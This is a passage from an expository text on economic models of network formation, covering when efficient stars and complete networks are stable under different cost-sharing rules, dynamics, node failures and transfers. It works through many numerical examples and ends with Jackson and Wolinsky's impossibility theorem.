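| 0.25 to 0.5 | Complete | Complete network lasts | Complete network fails |
| 0.5 to 1 | Star | Star lasts | Star lasts if the leaves pay |
| 1 to 25 | Star | Star fails | Star lasts if the leaves pay |
| 25 to 25.5 | Star | Star fails | Star fails |

The star is worth having up to a cost of 25.5. It lasts up to a cost of 25 if the leaves pay, but only up to 1 if the centre has to pay half. Most of the gap between when the star is worth having and when it lasts therefore comes from the centre's share of the cost. The two cases use different tests of stability, but this does not affect the comparison, because Olaizola and Valenciano show that a version of pairwise stability gives the same cost ranges for stars and complete networks in Bala and Goyal's model.

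A gap remains between 25 and 25.5 because a leaf ignores the 0.5 that its link brings to the centre. In general, this gap is δ wide whatever the size of the group, while the gap under equal payment is (n − 2)δ² wide, so equal payment can work better in small groups. With three players and δ = 0.5, a star lasts up to a cost of 0.75 if the leaves pay, and up to 1 under equal payment. It is better for the star to have the leaves pay only if n is greater than 2 + 1/δ, which is 4 when δ = 0.5.

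In the group of 100 with c = 12, the payment rule changes how the total payoff of 148.5 is distributed. Under equal payment, the centre loses 1,138.5 and each leaf gains 13. If the leaves pay the full 24 for each link, each leaf gains 1 and the centre gains 49.5. In a related model, Hojman and Szeidl (2008), in *Core and periphery in networks*, found that the only equilibrium is such a star, with a centre that maintains no links and earns more than anyone else. A high-earning centre is closer to what sociologists would expect of someone in a central position.

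### Links that one-sided payment leaves out

At low costs, one-sided payment can prevent links that would benefit the group. Suppose k is 0.4 and two leaves of a star consider a link. It would raise each one's benefits by 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which is more than the link costs. If they split the cost, each pays 0.2 and has a net gain of 0.05, but if one of them has to pay the full 0.4 for a benefit of 0.25, neither will form the link.

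With 100 players, the complete network has a total payoff of 2,970 at this cost, and the star has 2,484.9. The difference is 0.1 for each of the 4,851 pairs of leaves. The complete network is not an equilibrium, since whoever pays for a link would save 0.4 by cutting it and lose only 0.25 in benefits. Adding any missing link would raise the total payoff, so every equilibrium at costs between 0.25 and 0.5 has too few links.

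Splitting a link's cost equally works well between two leaves because they benefit equally. It works badly between a leaf and the centre of a large star, where the leaf's benefit is 25 and the centre's is 0.5. If the leaf covered about 98 percent of the cost and the centre the rest, the star would remain stable up to a total cost of 25.5 per link.

### What one-sided payment does not solve

When k is above δ, the star is an equilibrium, but so is the empty network, because the first person to form a link would pay k for a benefit of only δ. With δ = 0.5 and k = 1.2, a newcomer gains by paying for a link to the centre only if the star already has at least four members. At k = 24, the star needs at least 96. Under equal payment, the centre turns newcomers away at both values of k, however large the star is. One-sided payment removes this refusal, but the star must still grow large enough for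 newcomers to gain by joining, which is much easier at k = 1.2 than at k = 24.

A group can also settle on a network with a worse shape. *Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay* (De Jaegher and Kamphorst, 2010) studies Bala and Goyal's model when decay is slow enough that no equilibrium contains a loop. Anyone who forms a link then chooses the best-informed person in the part of the network it reaches. In large populations, some equilibria still leave people very far apart. The star in which the leaves form the links remains an equilibrium at the highest link costs, because a leaf that gave up its link would lose access to everyone, and everyone is close. Because decay is slow, however, the long distances in other equilibria reduce welfare only slightly.

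De Jaegher and Kamphorst also recall that with no decay, Bala and Goyal's only strict equilibrium with links is a star whose centre pays for every link. If a leaf paid for its own link, it would do just as well linking to another leaf, so the equilibrium would not be strict. With any decay, the leaf does better linking to the centre.

A more practical limitation is that a leaf cannot always bear the whole cost of a link. Someone can follow a stranger online without taking up any of the stranger's time, but a friendship needs attention from both people. Olaizola and Valenciano's own model covers cases between these two. A fraction δ of the value gets through a link if both players support it, and a smaller fraction α if only one does. Each supporter bears a cost c.

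Suppose there are 100 players, with δ = 0.5 and c = 1. A star with two-sided links would have a total payoff of 2,326.5, but its centre would withdraw its support. A star whose leaves alone support the links is stable, with a total payoff of about 329 if α is 0.2 and about 1,533 if α is 0.4. So even fairly poor one-sided contacts recover part of the loss. They also make two-sided links harder to sustain, because a centre that withdraws its support still gets α from each leaf. The centre keeps supporting a link only if c is below δ − α, so when α is 0.2 the limit on c falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

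*Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs* (Larrosa and Tohmé, 2026) considers a different rule, in which people pay a fee of 1 for every link on the paths that bring them information. Information flows one way and does not decay. Reaching n − 1 other people takes at least n − 1 links, and in a ring each person reaches everyone else and pays for exactly n − 1. If five people have information worth 14 in total, each gets 14 − 4 = 10 in a ring, and nobody can do better in any network. Strict equilibria are always rings, and they are efficient. This result relies on the absence of decay, because information that decayed would lose much of its value along a ring's long paths.

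### Chance meetings between short-sighted players

Bala and Goyal found that individual choices in their model lead quickly to an equilibrium in various circumstances. When links need consent, the order in which people meet can determine which network forms. Watts (2001), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, studied this in the symmetric connections model. As Jackson describes it, the process begins with no links, and in each period one pair of players is chosen at random. The two form, keep or cut a link by the same rules as in pairwise stability, considering only the immediate effect on their payoffs.

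When c is below δ − δ², every pair forms a link on meeting, and the group ends up with the complete network. When c is above δ, no links ever form, because any two people who met would both lose by forming the first one.

When the cost of a link is between these values, the star is stable, but a group that starts with no links is unlikely to reach it. The star forms only if each of the other players has their first meeting with the player who becomes the centre.

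1. A player with no links forms one with the first person they meet, since each of the two gains at least δ − c.
2. Nobody who has a link ever loses their last one. Cutting it would cost both ends at least δ and save each of them only c.
3. To complete the star, the centre has to accept a last leaf. If that player already has a link with another leaf, the two are already two steps apart. The centre would gain only δ − δ², which is less than c, so it refuses.
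4. The last leaf must therefore have had no links before meeting the centre. The same reasoning applies to the leaf before it, and so on back to the first.

The probability follows from counting pairs. Suppose a star has m players, with m at least 3, and the other n − m have no links. The next meeting that involves an unlinked player is with the centre with a probability of 2/(n + m − 1). When there is only a single pair, either of them can become the centre, so the probability is twice as high, or 4/(n + 1). With five players, the chance of a star is

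(4/6) × (2/7) × (2/8) = 1/21

| Players | Chance that a star forms |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100 percent |
| 4 | 27 percent |
| 5 | 4.8 percent |
| 6 | 0.6 percent |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.4 million |

The chance that the efficient network forms falls towards zero as the group grows, because each extra player must also meet the centre before meeting anyone else. Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, describe the same pattern in research on such processes, which finds that early meetings decide whether the efficient network forms and that it is less likely to form in larger groups.

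Failing to form the star does much less harm here than when c is above δ, because everyone still ends up with links and the other networks can be nearly as good, as with five players and δ = 0.5. The order of meetings therefore explains why a group links up in the wrong pattern more than why it forms no links.

Jackson discusses how players can leave the empty network, using an idea he and Watts proposed in later work. Players occasionally make mistakes, so a link sometimes forms or breaks against their wishes. The group can therefore leave any network eventually, and the question becomes which networks it spends most of its time in.

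With five players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, only the ring and the empty network are stable. Getting from the empty network to the ring takes at least three mistakes. Linking to someone with no links brings a benefit of only 0.5 and costs 0.55, so players get their first links only by mistake, and one mistake can give a first link to at most two of the five. Getting from the ring to the empty network takes only one mistake. If a link in the ring breaks by accident, the two players who lost it have one link each, and their remaining neighbours may drop them before the ring closes again. The other links are then dropped too. If mistakes are rare, the group spends nearly all its time with no links.

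### Moves by larger groups

Five people could avoid this by agreeing to form the ring together. Jackson describes a concept called strong stability that allows such agreements. Under it, any group of people may add links among themselves and cut any links they have. A network is strongly stable if no group can, through such changes, make one of its members better off without making another member worse off.

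For five players with δ = 0.5, the ring passes this test when c is between 0.5 and 0.5625. The empty network fails it, because all five would gain by forming the ring. In this narrow range, group agreements are enough to move players out of the empty network, although the ring is worth less than the star.

Between 0.5625 and 0.75, where the ring is a prisoner's dilemma, no network passes. Players can agree to form a network, but that isn't enough if they can't also commit to keeping it. Above 0.75, the empty network passes, because no set of players can form links without making at least one of its members worse off.

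Jackson thinks the test suits a few firms better than friendships in a large society, because it assumes that people know the whole network and can coordinate their moves.

### Looking ahead

Farsighted players judge a step by the network it eventually leads to. They may accept a link that lowers their payoff at first if they expect more links to follow. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, for example, four farsighted players could build the line A–B–C–D, which short-sighted players would never start. First A links with B and C links with D, which leaves each player with a payoff of −0.1. Then B and C link, and all four payoffs become positive.

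Foresight may also help to preserve the line. B would gain 0.1 by dropping A, but C would then have a negative payoff in the middle of a line of three and would want to leave too. If the remaining links were then dropped, B would end up with a payoff of zero. Whether this deters B depends on what B expects the others to do next, since B would also prefer another line with somebody else in the middle.

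A star with four players would have a total payoff of 0.9, compared with 0.65 for the line, but its centre would get −0.3. A player who starts with no links and foresees this will not agree to become the centre. If a star already exists, its centre can cut all its links and get zero. So when c is above δ, foresight can lead players to form the first few unprofitable links, but not to accept a permanent loss.

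*Farsightedly stable networks* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2009) developed a general test for farsighted players, which selects a set of networks that players would reach from any other network. At least one such set always exists. If one network Pareto-dominates all the others, the test selects only that network. In the symmetric connections model, this condition holds when c is below δ − δ², where everybody likes the complete network best, and when c is so high that not even a leaf could gain from a star. Between these two ranges, the condition fails because each player would rather be a leaf than the centre.

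Vannetelbosch, Grandjean and Mauleon (2009), in *Connections Among Farsighted Agents*, study what happens when the members of each component instead divide its value equally. They prove that farsighted players then end up with exactly the efficient networks if and only if the value of networks is "top convex", meaning that no smaller group could give its members a higher average payoff on its own than the efficient network gives everyone. The symmetric connections model meets this condition, so the result covers the star when a link costs more than δ, but only because equal sharing removes the centre's loss.

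### Patient players who can punish

In Song and van der Schaar's model, players have another reason to keep links, the fear of punishment. As in Watts's model, a pair is chosen at random each period, but anyone can cut any of their links at any time. Players receive a payoff every period, and a payoff one period away is worth γ times as much to them as the same payoff now, so patient players have a γ close to 1.

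The players form and keep only the links in a target network. If anyone deviates, they all cut all their links for K periods and then start again. Nobody can gain by acting differently during the punishment, because a link needs two willing players.

Song and van der Schaar prove that if the target gives every player a positive payoff, there is a K for which sufficiently patient players will build it from any starting point and keep it. The ring of five with c = 0.6 meets this condition. A player who cuts a link gains 0.0375 for one period, then loses 0.3 in each period of punishment. The ring also meets their further condition for resisting breakaway groups, because no subgroup can do better on its own.

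But they also prove that no network can last if it gives someone a negative payoff, no matter how patient the players are. In the symmetric model, an efficient star gives its centre a positive payoff only when c is below δ, and at those costs short-sighted players would keep it anyway. Patience and punishment can therefore make sure that a group reaches the star when it is already stable, but they can't sustain a fixed star at costs where its centre makes a loss.

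Players could in principle take turns at the center of the star, so that each got an equal share of its total over time. Song and van der Schaar's theorem does not cover this, because it concerns networks that eventually stop changing. Suppose that the group could rearrange all its links for free after every period, and that anyone who refused a turn would have no links from then on. In the group of 100 with c = 12, a player would lose 1,138.5 in its period at the center and gain 13 in each of the next 99. Accepting the turn would be worthwhile only if γ were at least about 0.9975.

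Players need relatively little information. They have to learn from a public signal whether they should currently be cooperating or punishing, but they don't need to know who broke the rules or when. Song and van der Schaar compare the signal to a newspaper, a television programme or a website. In a three-player example by Dutta, Ghosal and Ray, patient players can't sustain the efficient network if they know only the previous period's network and which pair is now meeting. With the signal they can, if γ is above 0.97 and punishments last at least 60 periods. When γ is 0.97, players value a payoff about 23 periods away half as much as one now.

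These conditions would be much harder to meet in large groups. Somebody would have to notice when one link out of thousands is missing. Punishments would also have to last longer, because the proof requires K to be long enough for the group to build the target network and profit from it. If one pair meets per period, it takes about 23 periods on average for all the linked pairs in a particular ring of five to meet, and about 25,600 for those in a particular star of 100, though real groups can have many meetings at once.

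Mistakes are also a problem because one person's error triggers punishment for everyone. Song and van der Schaar show that the target network is still in place most of the time if errors are rare enough, but how rare they must be depends on the size of the group. If each player makes an error in one period out of 1,000 and punishments last 60 periods, three players would be cooperating about 85 percent of the time and 100 players only about 15 percent, even if rebuilding the network took no time.

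## Unequal players and unreliable nodes

In the symmetric model, any player could be the centre of the star. When some players are more valuable than others, it matters who is at the centre, and the best network may be neither a star nor complete. Olaizola and Valenciano (2021) worked out the efficient networks for this case in *Efficiency and stability in the connections model with heterogeneous nodes*. In their version, player j is worth vⱼ to every other player, while decay and link costs are the same for all.

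### When some players are worth more

Suppose players i and j already share a contact. A direct link raises i's benefits by (δ − δ²)vⱼ and j's by (δ − δ²)vᵢ. It costs 2c in total, so it is worthwhile for the group if

vᵢ + vⱼ > 2c/(δ − δ²)

If every value is 1, this is the familiar condition that c is below δ − δ², so either all pairs meet it or none do. If values are unequal, some pairs may meet the condition and others may not.

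To find the best network, a planner can start with a star around the most valuable player. The planner then adds links between the other players, starting with the pair with the highest combined value and stopping when the next link would not raise the network's net value. Finally, the planner drops the least valuable players if connecting them lowers that net value. This works because the star already puts everybody within two steps of each other, so an extra link can only turn an indirect contact into a direct one, and the gain from doing so is largest for the pairs with the highest combined value.

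For example, let A, B, C and D have values of 4, 3, 2.5 and 0.5, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Adding a direct link between two players already connected through A then raises the total payoff only if their combined value is more than 4. The combined value is 5.5 for B and C, 3.5 for B and D, and 3 for C and D, so the best network is the star around A plus a link between B and C. Its total payoff is 9.375, compared with 9 for both the star alone and the complete network.

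This is a nested split graph, which means that a player's contacts are also contacts of everyone with more links. For example, D's only contact is A, who is also a contact of B and C. In an efficient network, a more valuable player never has fewer links than a less valuable one. Stars and complete networks are the two extremes of nested split graphs.

The players would not keep this network if they split the cost of each link equally. A gets only 0.25 from D, less than its 0.5 share of the cost, so A cuts the link. B and C would not accept D either. A, B and C all want links with one another, so the only stable network is a triangle with D left out, and its total is 6.5. D has the least to offer and loses the most from being excluded, since it would have gained 2.875 from the link with A, but it has no way to persuade anyone to accept a link.

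Unequal values can also block a link that affects nobody else. Suppose two players worth 4 and 1 already share a contact, again with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.5. A link between them would bring 0.25 to the more valuable player and 1 to the other. The combined benefit of 1.25 exceeds the link's total cost of 1, but the more valuable player refuses because they would lose 0.25 after paying their own cost of 0.5. This cannot happen between two leaves in the symmetric model.

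Olaizola and Valenciano also let the two players joined by a link divide its cost however they like. In the example with four players, A keeps the link with D if D pays at least 0.75 of the total cost of 1, and the efficient network is then stable. More generally, they prove that a connected network in which the links follow the ranking by value is efficient if it is stable under free division of costs. Such a network can be efficient without being stable when a player's only contact is the most valuable player.

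Another of their examples separates the two reasons for a missing link. Three players, each worth 10, are all linked to one another, and a fourth is worth v. Decay is faster, with δ = 0.2, and a link costs each of its two players c = 1.5. If the fourth player links to one of the three, the fourth player gains 2.8, the partner gains 0.2v and the other two gain 0.04v each, before subtracting the link's total cost of 3.

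- The group gains from the link if v is above about 0.71.
- The two ends gain jointly if v is above 1.
- The partner gains under an equal split only if v is above 7.5.

Between 1 and 7.5, the link is missing only because of how the players split its cost. Between 0.71 and 1, it is missing because the other two players benefit without paying, and no split of the cost between the two ends can fix that.

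### Cheap links nearby and expensive links far away

Costs can differ as well as values. *Spatial social networks* (Gilles and Johnson, 2000) introduced a version of the connections model in which the cost of a link depends on the distance between the two players. This distance can be geographical or can represent social or individual differences. Gilles and Johnson placed players along a line and found a wide variety of stable networks.

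*The Economics of Small Worlds* (Jackson and Rogers, 2004) uses a simpler geography, in which players live on islands with J players each. A link within an island costs each of the two players c, and a link between islands costs each of them a larger amount, C. If c is below δ − δ², everyone on an island links to everyone else there, in both stable and efficient networks. This condition doesn't determine how many bridges, or links between islands, the players build.

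Take two islands with no bridge between them. The first bridge gives each of its ends one new direct contact and J − 1 new contacts at distance 2, so each end is willing to build it if

C < δ + (J − 1)δ²

But everybody else on the two islands gains access to the other side as well. Counting all the new connections, the bridge benefits the group if

C < δ + 2(J − 1)δ² + (J − 1)²δ³

With ten players on each island and δ = 0.5, these limits are 2.75 and 15.125. At C = 3, for example, the two players linked by the bridge would each lose 0.25, while each of the other 18 would gain 1.375. The islands stay apart, and the group forgoes a net gain of 24.25. The two players would refuse the bridge even if they pooled their payoffs, so the problem is a true externality, which is not the case when the centre of a star refuses the last leaf.

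Once one bridge exists, everybody can already reach the other island, and a second is worth much less. It still shortens some routes from three steps to two. If there are L bridges, a new one between two players who have none brings each of them

δ − δ³ + (J − L − 1)(δ² − δ³)

Their neighbours gain too, because they can now reach the person at the far end of the new bridge in two steps. This doubles the second term in the group's calculation, as Jackson and Rogers' analysis of efficient networks shows. Comparing the private and group gains shows how many bridges people will build and how many they should build. The figures below are for two islands of ten with δ = 0.5 and benefits that extend at least three steps.

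| Cost of a bridge to each end, C | Bridges in a stable network | Bridges in the best network | Total payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 1.05 | 4 | 7 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 24.25 |

In every row with a loss, the group could reach the best network just by adding bridges, so these networks are under-connected in Buechel and Hellmann's sense. The loss is small as long as people build at least one bridge and large when they build none, so it does not rise steadily with cost.

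Jackson and Rogers were mainly interested in how the islands model explains "small worlds". Many real social networks have this form, in which people's friends tend to know each other but even strangers are only a few steps apart. The model produces both features because links within a group have a low cost and a single distant link gives access to a whole group. A network can therefore have short paths between everybody and still have too few bridges.

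With many islands, the best network may connect them all through one person. Jackson and Rogers give an example where every player on every other island links directly to the same player on the first. If C is above δ − δ², that player would cut these links, because each contact would still be two steps away through a neighbour. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who connect separate groups may expect favours in return, but that these favours are generally worth less than the full value those people create.

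Simulations suggest that networks also have too few links and too few central players when costs rise gradually with distance. In *Inefficiencies in a model of spatial networks formation with positive externalities*, Carayol, Roux and Yıldızoğlu (2008) placed 20 players around a circle and made the cost of a link proportional to the distance between its ends. They let randomly chosen pairs form and cut links for 20,000 periods, with occasional mistakes. They compared the results with good networks found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the best candidates so far.

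Players built networks with fewer links than the best ones the algorithm found. In the algorithm's networks, the additional links went mostly to one or a few central players, who shortened the routes between everyone else. Self-interested players did not take on this role because it required costly links to distant players. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best network, although Carayol and colleagues ran it three times for each case and kept the best result. If it missed the best network, the comparison understates how much payoff the players lost.

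### When nodes may fail

If the centre of a star disappears, all its leaves lose their connections to one another, which is another weakness that the standard model ignores. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* studies players who each survive independently with probability p. They pay for their links before they know who will survive. A player who fails has still paid but gets nothing, and the survivors can use only the links that remain among them. Firms choosing suppliers and banks choosing trading partners face similar decisions.

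Write q = 1 − p for the probability that a player fails. The complete network is the best one if c is below

p²(δ − δ² + qⁿ⁻²δ²)

and the empty network is the best one if c is above

p²δ + ((n − 2)/2)p³δ²

Both limits match those of the original theorem when p = 1. The factor p² appears because a direct link is useful only if both its ends survive. Two leaves of a star can reach each other only if the centre survives too, which gives the factor p³. The term with qⁿ⁻² accounts for the chance that all the other players fail, which leaves two players without a direct link unable to reach each other.

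Without failures, the star is the best network at every link cost between the two limits. With failures and at least four players, it is best only in the upper part of that range. At lower costs, every optimal network has more links than the star but fewer than the complete network. The extra links provide alternative routes, which are worth their cost when links are fairly cheap.

Just above the lower limit, the best network is the complete network with as many links removed as possible without any player losing more than one. Two players who lose their link can then still reach each other through any other surviving player, which would not be true if two of the missing links shared a player. With six players, the planner removes three links and keeps 12.

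With four players, the same procedure removes two links and leaves a ring, which is the best network throughout the intermediate range. The range ends at a cost of p²δ + p³(1 − 2p)δ², where the star becomes best. The figures below are for δ = 0.5.

| Survival probability p | Complete network best | Ring best | Star best | Star's centre cuts links if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.25 | – | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
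| 0.9 | Below 0.205 | 0.205 to 0.259 | 0.259 to 0.587 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.078 | 0.078 to 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.156 | 0.125 |

At p = 0.9 and c = 0.23, the ring has an expected total payoff of about 2.20, compared with 2.14 for the star and 2.10 for the complete network. Players on opposite sides of the ring have two possible intermediaries, and the chance that at least one survives is 99 percent. Two leaves of a star depend on one intermediary, who has a 90 percent chance of surviving.

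The ring is also stable at every cost at which it is best, so four players can keep the efficient network at intermediate costs. The star is not always stable when it is best, because its centre expects only p²δ from each link and cuts links once c exceeds that amount. At p = 0.9, the centre cuts links when c is above 0.405, although the star remains the best network up to 0.587. At p = 0.5, the centre would cut links at every cost at which the star is the only best network.

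The same conflict exists for every group of three or more, every decay factor and every survival probability between 0 and 1. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* proves that there is always a range of link costs in which no efficient network is pairwise stable. The proof has two steps:

1. As in the model without failures, no network has a higher benefit per link than the star. Links beyond those of a star therefore add less per link than the star's average, so they stop being worthwhile at a lower cost than the star itself does. This leaves a range just below the upper limit in which only the star is efficient.
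2. The upper limit is also higher than p²δ, so part of that range lies above p²δ. There, the centre gains by cutting any of its links.

The empty network is stable in this range, as it is without failures when c is above δ. The range is at most ((n − 2)/2)p³δ² wide, so it shrinks as failures become more likely. At p = 0.9, this bound is 27 percent below the width without failures.

### Building a network one link at a time

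The same study tested whether a planner who cares only about total payoff could find the best network by adding one link at a time. The procedure starts with no links, repeatedly adds whichever link raises the total most, and stops when no single link would raise it. The tests covered 72 cases, combining groups of six to nine players with 18 levels of link cost, all with δ = 0.5 and a survival probability of only 0.1. An exhaustive search found the true optimum in each case.

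The procedure found the optimum in the 50 cases where the complete network was best and missed it in the other 22. In seven of those 22 it added no links, because c was above p²δ and the first link would have lowered the total payoff. The best network had a positive payoff in all seven, and the planner got none of it.

Deleting links one at a time from the complete network worked better, missing the optimum in eight of the 22 cases, by at most 9 percent. A planner limited to small changes may therefore do better to start with too many links than with none, at least in small groups with such a high risk of failure. The tests do not show whether the same holds when most players survive.

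However, having too many links can greatly reduce the total payoff if the planner misjudges the risk. Suppose that 30 players have δ = 0.5 and c = 0.08, and the planner chooses among networks that divide players into groups and link everyone to everyone outside their own group. A planner who expects 90 percent of players to survive builds all 435 possible links. If only 30 percent survive on average, the total payoff is negative and falls short of the best attainable payoff by more than seven times that amount. A planner who expects 30 percent to survive when 90 percent do builds 81 links and loses about 31 percent of the attainable payoff. In general, underestimating survival can lose the entire attainable payoff, but it never leaves the group worse off than with no links.

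### Links of variable strength

The models so far treat a link as either present or absent, but people can also keep up some relationships better than others. Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Communication Networks with Endogenous Link Strength*, give each player a fixed amount of time, X, to divide among relationships. If i puts xᵢ into a link and j puts in xⱼ, its strength is

φ(xᵢ) + φ(xⱼ)

The function φ converts time into link strength. Bloch and Dutta assume that φ is convex, meaning that each additional hour adds at least as much strength as the one before. They assume this because starting any communication takes some fixed effort. The value of an indirect contact is the product of the strengths of the links on the path to it, so two links of strength 0.5 deliver 0.25, as in the standard model when δ = 0.5.

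The efficient network is again a star, and only stars can be stable under Bloch and Dutta's tests. The centre has no reason to withdraw, since time has no use outside relationships and players can invest in a link without their partner's consent. But when the centre decides how to divide its time, it considers only the strength of its own links, although the group also benefits from strong routes between leaves.

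Suppose five players in a star each have X = 0.4 units of time, and each unit spent on a link adds one unit of strength. The leaves put all their time into their links with the centre. If the centre divides its time equally, all four links have a strength of 0.5 and the total payoff is 7.0. If it puts all its time into one link, that link has a strength of 0.8, the others have 0.4, and the total is 6.88. The centre receives 2.0 in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the equal split, which is better for the group. Bloch and Dutta show that the equal star can be stable in this linear case if X is large enough. The minimum X is about 0.25 for five players and falls towards zero as the group grows.

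If returns to time increase even slightly, the centre prefers the arrangement that is worse for the group. Suppose a quarter of its time adds 0.098 to a link instead of 0.1, while all of its time still adds 0.4. Dividing its time equally gives the centre 1.992, so it gains by concentrating on one leaf. The group then has the right links, but three of them are too weak, and its total is 6.88 instead of 6.96. Bloch and Dutta prove that whenever returns strictly increase, the only stable network is a star whose centre puts all its time into a single link.

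The star loses its advantage if a link is only as strong as the smaller of the two investments. The centre then has to match each leaf's investment out of its own limited time, so the leaves cannot use most of theirs. For groups of three to seven, the efficient network is a ring in which everyone divides their time equally between two neighbours, and this ring is also stable.

Bloch and Dutta fix the total time that people spend on relationships, so people can divide it badly but cannot spend too little. In *Spatial interactions*, people pay to travel and choose how often to meet, and they meet less often than would be best for the group.

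## Whether payments between players close the gap

In the star of five with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, each leaf gains 0.65 from its link, while the centre loses 0.1 on each link. A leaf could therefore pay the centre to keep the link and still gain. Such payments are common outside friendship. When two airlines agree to sell seats on each other's flights, for example, they also agree how to split the revenue. Bloch and Jackson (2004) give this example in *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players*, a working paper published in a journal in 2007, and argue that many agreements would not exist without payments, in money or in kind.

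### What a leaf can pay the centre

Suppose each leaf pays the centre p. The centre keeps a link if δ − c + p is at least zero, and the leaf keeps it if δ + (n − 2)δ² − c − p is at least zero. The payment therefore has to satisfy

c − δ ≤ p ≤ δ + (n − 2)δ² − c

A payment between these limits exists exactly when c is below δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ², which is also the highest cost at which the star is efficient. So payments can sustain the star whenever it is efficient. The centre gains nothing by cutting several links at once, because the benefit it gets from each leaf doesn't depend on its other links. As before, two leaves have no reason to link to each other.

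For five players with c = 0.6, any payment from 0.1 to 0.65 works.

| Payment from each leaf | Centre's payoff | Each leaf's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 (leaf covers the whole cost of the link) | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 2.2 | 0 |

The range of payments the players would agree to narrows as the link cost c rises. At c = 0.8 the payment has to be between 0.3 and 0.45, and at c = 0.875 it has to be exactly 0.375.

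Paying the centre has the same effect as taking on more of the link's cost. Olaizola and Valenciano consider it more realistic to let the two linked players divide the cost freely than to assume an equal split. They point out that if a law imposed equal shares, people might pay each other secretly.

Payments help much less when a group has no links. At c = 0.6, two isolated players who form a link lose a combined 0.2, so no payment between them can leave both better off. The empty network therefore remains stable whenever c is above δ.

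Payments do make the empty network easier to leave, however. Suppose c = 0.6, two players form a link by mistake, and a third arrives before they cut it. The newcomer would gain 0.15 by linking to one of them, who would lose 0.1, so a payment between those amounts makes the link worthwhile for both. The fourth and fifth players can pay more, so a single mistaken link can be enough to start a star. At c = 0.7, the star needs two links before a newcomer gains enough to cover the central player's loss, and at c = 0.8 it needs three. In a group of 100 with c = 12, it needs 93.

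### When bargaining sets the payment

A range of payments would sustain the star, so the players have to bargain. Jackson and Wolinsky study a rule they call equal bargaining power, under which the two players joined by each link gain equally from it, compared with what each would get if the link did not exist.

Take three players in a line, A–B–C. Without the link between B and C, A and B would be a pair with δ − c each, and C would have nothing. B's payoff in the line must therefore exceed δ − c by exactly as much as C's payoff exceeds zero. The same applies to B and A. The line's total is 4δ + 2δ² − 4c, which gives

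- δ + (2/3)δ² − c for each end player
- 2δ + (2/3)δ² − 2c for the middle player

Each end player pays the middle player δ²/3, a third of the benefit of reaching the other end.

The end players, A and C, can avoid this payment by linking to each other, which forms a triangle where everyone gets 2δ − 2c. They gain from linking if c is below δ − (2/3)δ², but the triangle is less valuable than the line if c is above δ − δ². When c is between these two values, the inefficient triangle is the only stable network. With δ = 0.5, the range is 0.25 to 0.333, and the payoffs at c = 0.3 are as follows.

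| Network | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line without payments | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Line with equal bargaining power | 0.367 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 1.3 |
| Triangle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Without payments, A and C would each lose 0.05 by linking, so the line is stable. With bargaining, each gains 0.033 by linking, while B loses 0.167. Payments that depend on bargaining positions can destroy an efficient network that would have lasted without them, leaving the group with too many links.

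An employer may prefer the triangle for a similar reason. Jackson and Wolinsky describe a firm whose output depends on how its three workers communicate. Each worker bargains for half of what the firm would lose if that worker quit. At c = 0.3, the triangle produces 0.1 less than the line but earns the firm more profit, 0.4 instead of 0.392, because no worker is in a key position, so wages are lower.

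Larger stars have the same weakness. Jackson and Wolinsky extend a result of Roger Myerson's to show that equal bargaining power gives players their Shapley values. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total across all the orders in which the players could join. Together, two leaves get 2δ² from their connection through the centre. This value requires all three players, so each receives a third. A leaf therefore pays the centre δ²/3 for every other leaf it reaches, and two leaves would link to each other whenever c is below δ − (2/3)δ², whatever the size of the star.

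At higher costs, bargaining does help keep the star together. With five players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, each leaf pays the centre 0.25, so the centre gets 0.6 and each leaf gets 0.4. But the payment does not rise with the cost of a link. Once c is above 0.75, the payments no longer cover the centre's losses, and the centre would do better to cut all its links, even though the star is worth having until c reaches 0.875. This does not show up in a test for pairwise stability, which considers cutting only one link at a time. After a single cut, the centre would collect less from the remaining leaves and be worse off.

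With n players and equal bargaining power, the centre's payoff is positive as long as the link cost is below δ + ((n − 2)/3)δ². This covers two thirds of the cost range in which the star is efficient but the centre would leave if there were no payments.

### The impossibility theorem

Equal bargaining power is only one way of dividing a network's value. An allocation rule specifies what each player gets in every possible network, and can represent the outcome of bargaining or a system of taxes and subsidies. Jackson and Wolinsky asked whether any such rule could always make an efficient network stable, no matter how much each network is worth. They required the rule to satisfy the two conditions behind constrained efficiency. Anonymity means that payoffs depend on players' positions in the network and not their identities. Component balance means that the players in each component share exactly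 the value it produces. This second condition applies only where a component's value does not depend on how players outside it are linked.

They proved that with three or more players, no rule meeting both conditions succeeds in every case. One case in which every such rule fails is enough to prove this. Let ε be a small positive number, and suppose that among three players a single link is worth 1, a line is worth 1 + ε, and a triangle is worth 1, so the line is efficient.

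1. If there is only one link, its two ends get 1/2 each. Component balance prevents them from sharing with the third player, and anonymity requires equal shares.
2. In the triangle, anonymity gives everybody 1/3.
3. In the line, the middle player must get at least 1/2, or they would cut a link and get 1/2 in the remaining pair.
4. That leaves at most 1/2 + ε for the two end players, who are in identical positions, so each gets at most 1/4 + ε/2.
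5. If ε is below 1/6, this is less than 1/3, so the end players link to each other and the line is not stable.

If ε = 0.1, for example, the middle player needs at least 0.5 of the line's total value of 1.1. That leaves at most 0.3 for each end player, so both prefer the triangle. To extend the proof to larger groups, Jackson and Wolinsky assume that any network with a link to a fourth player is worth nothing.

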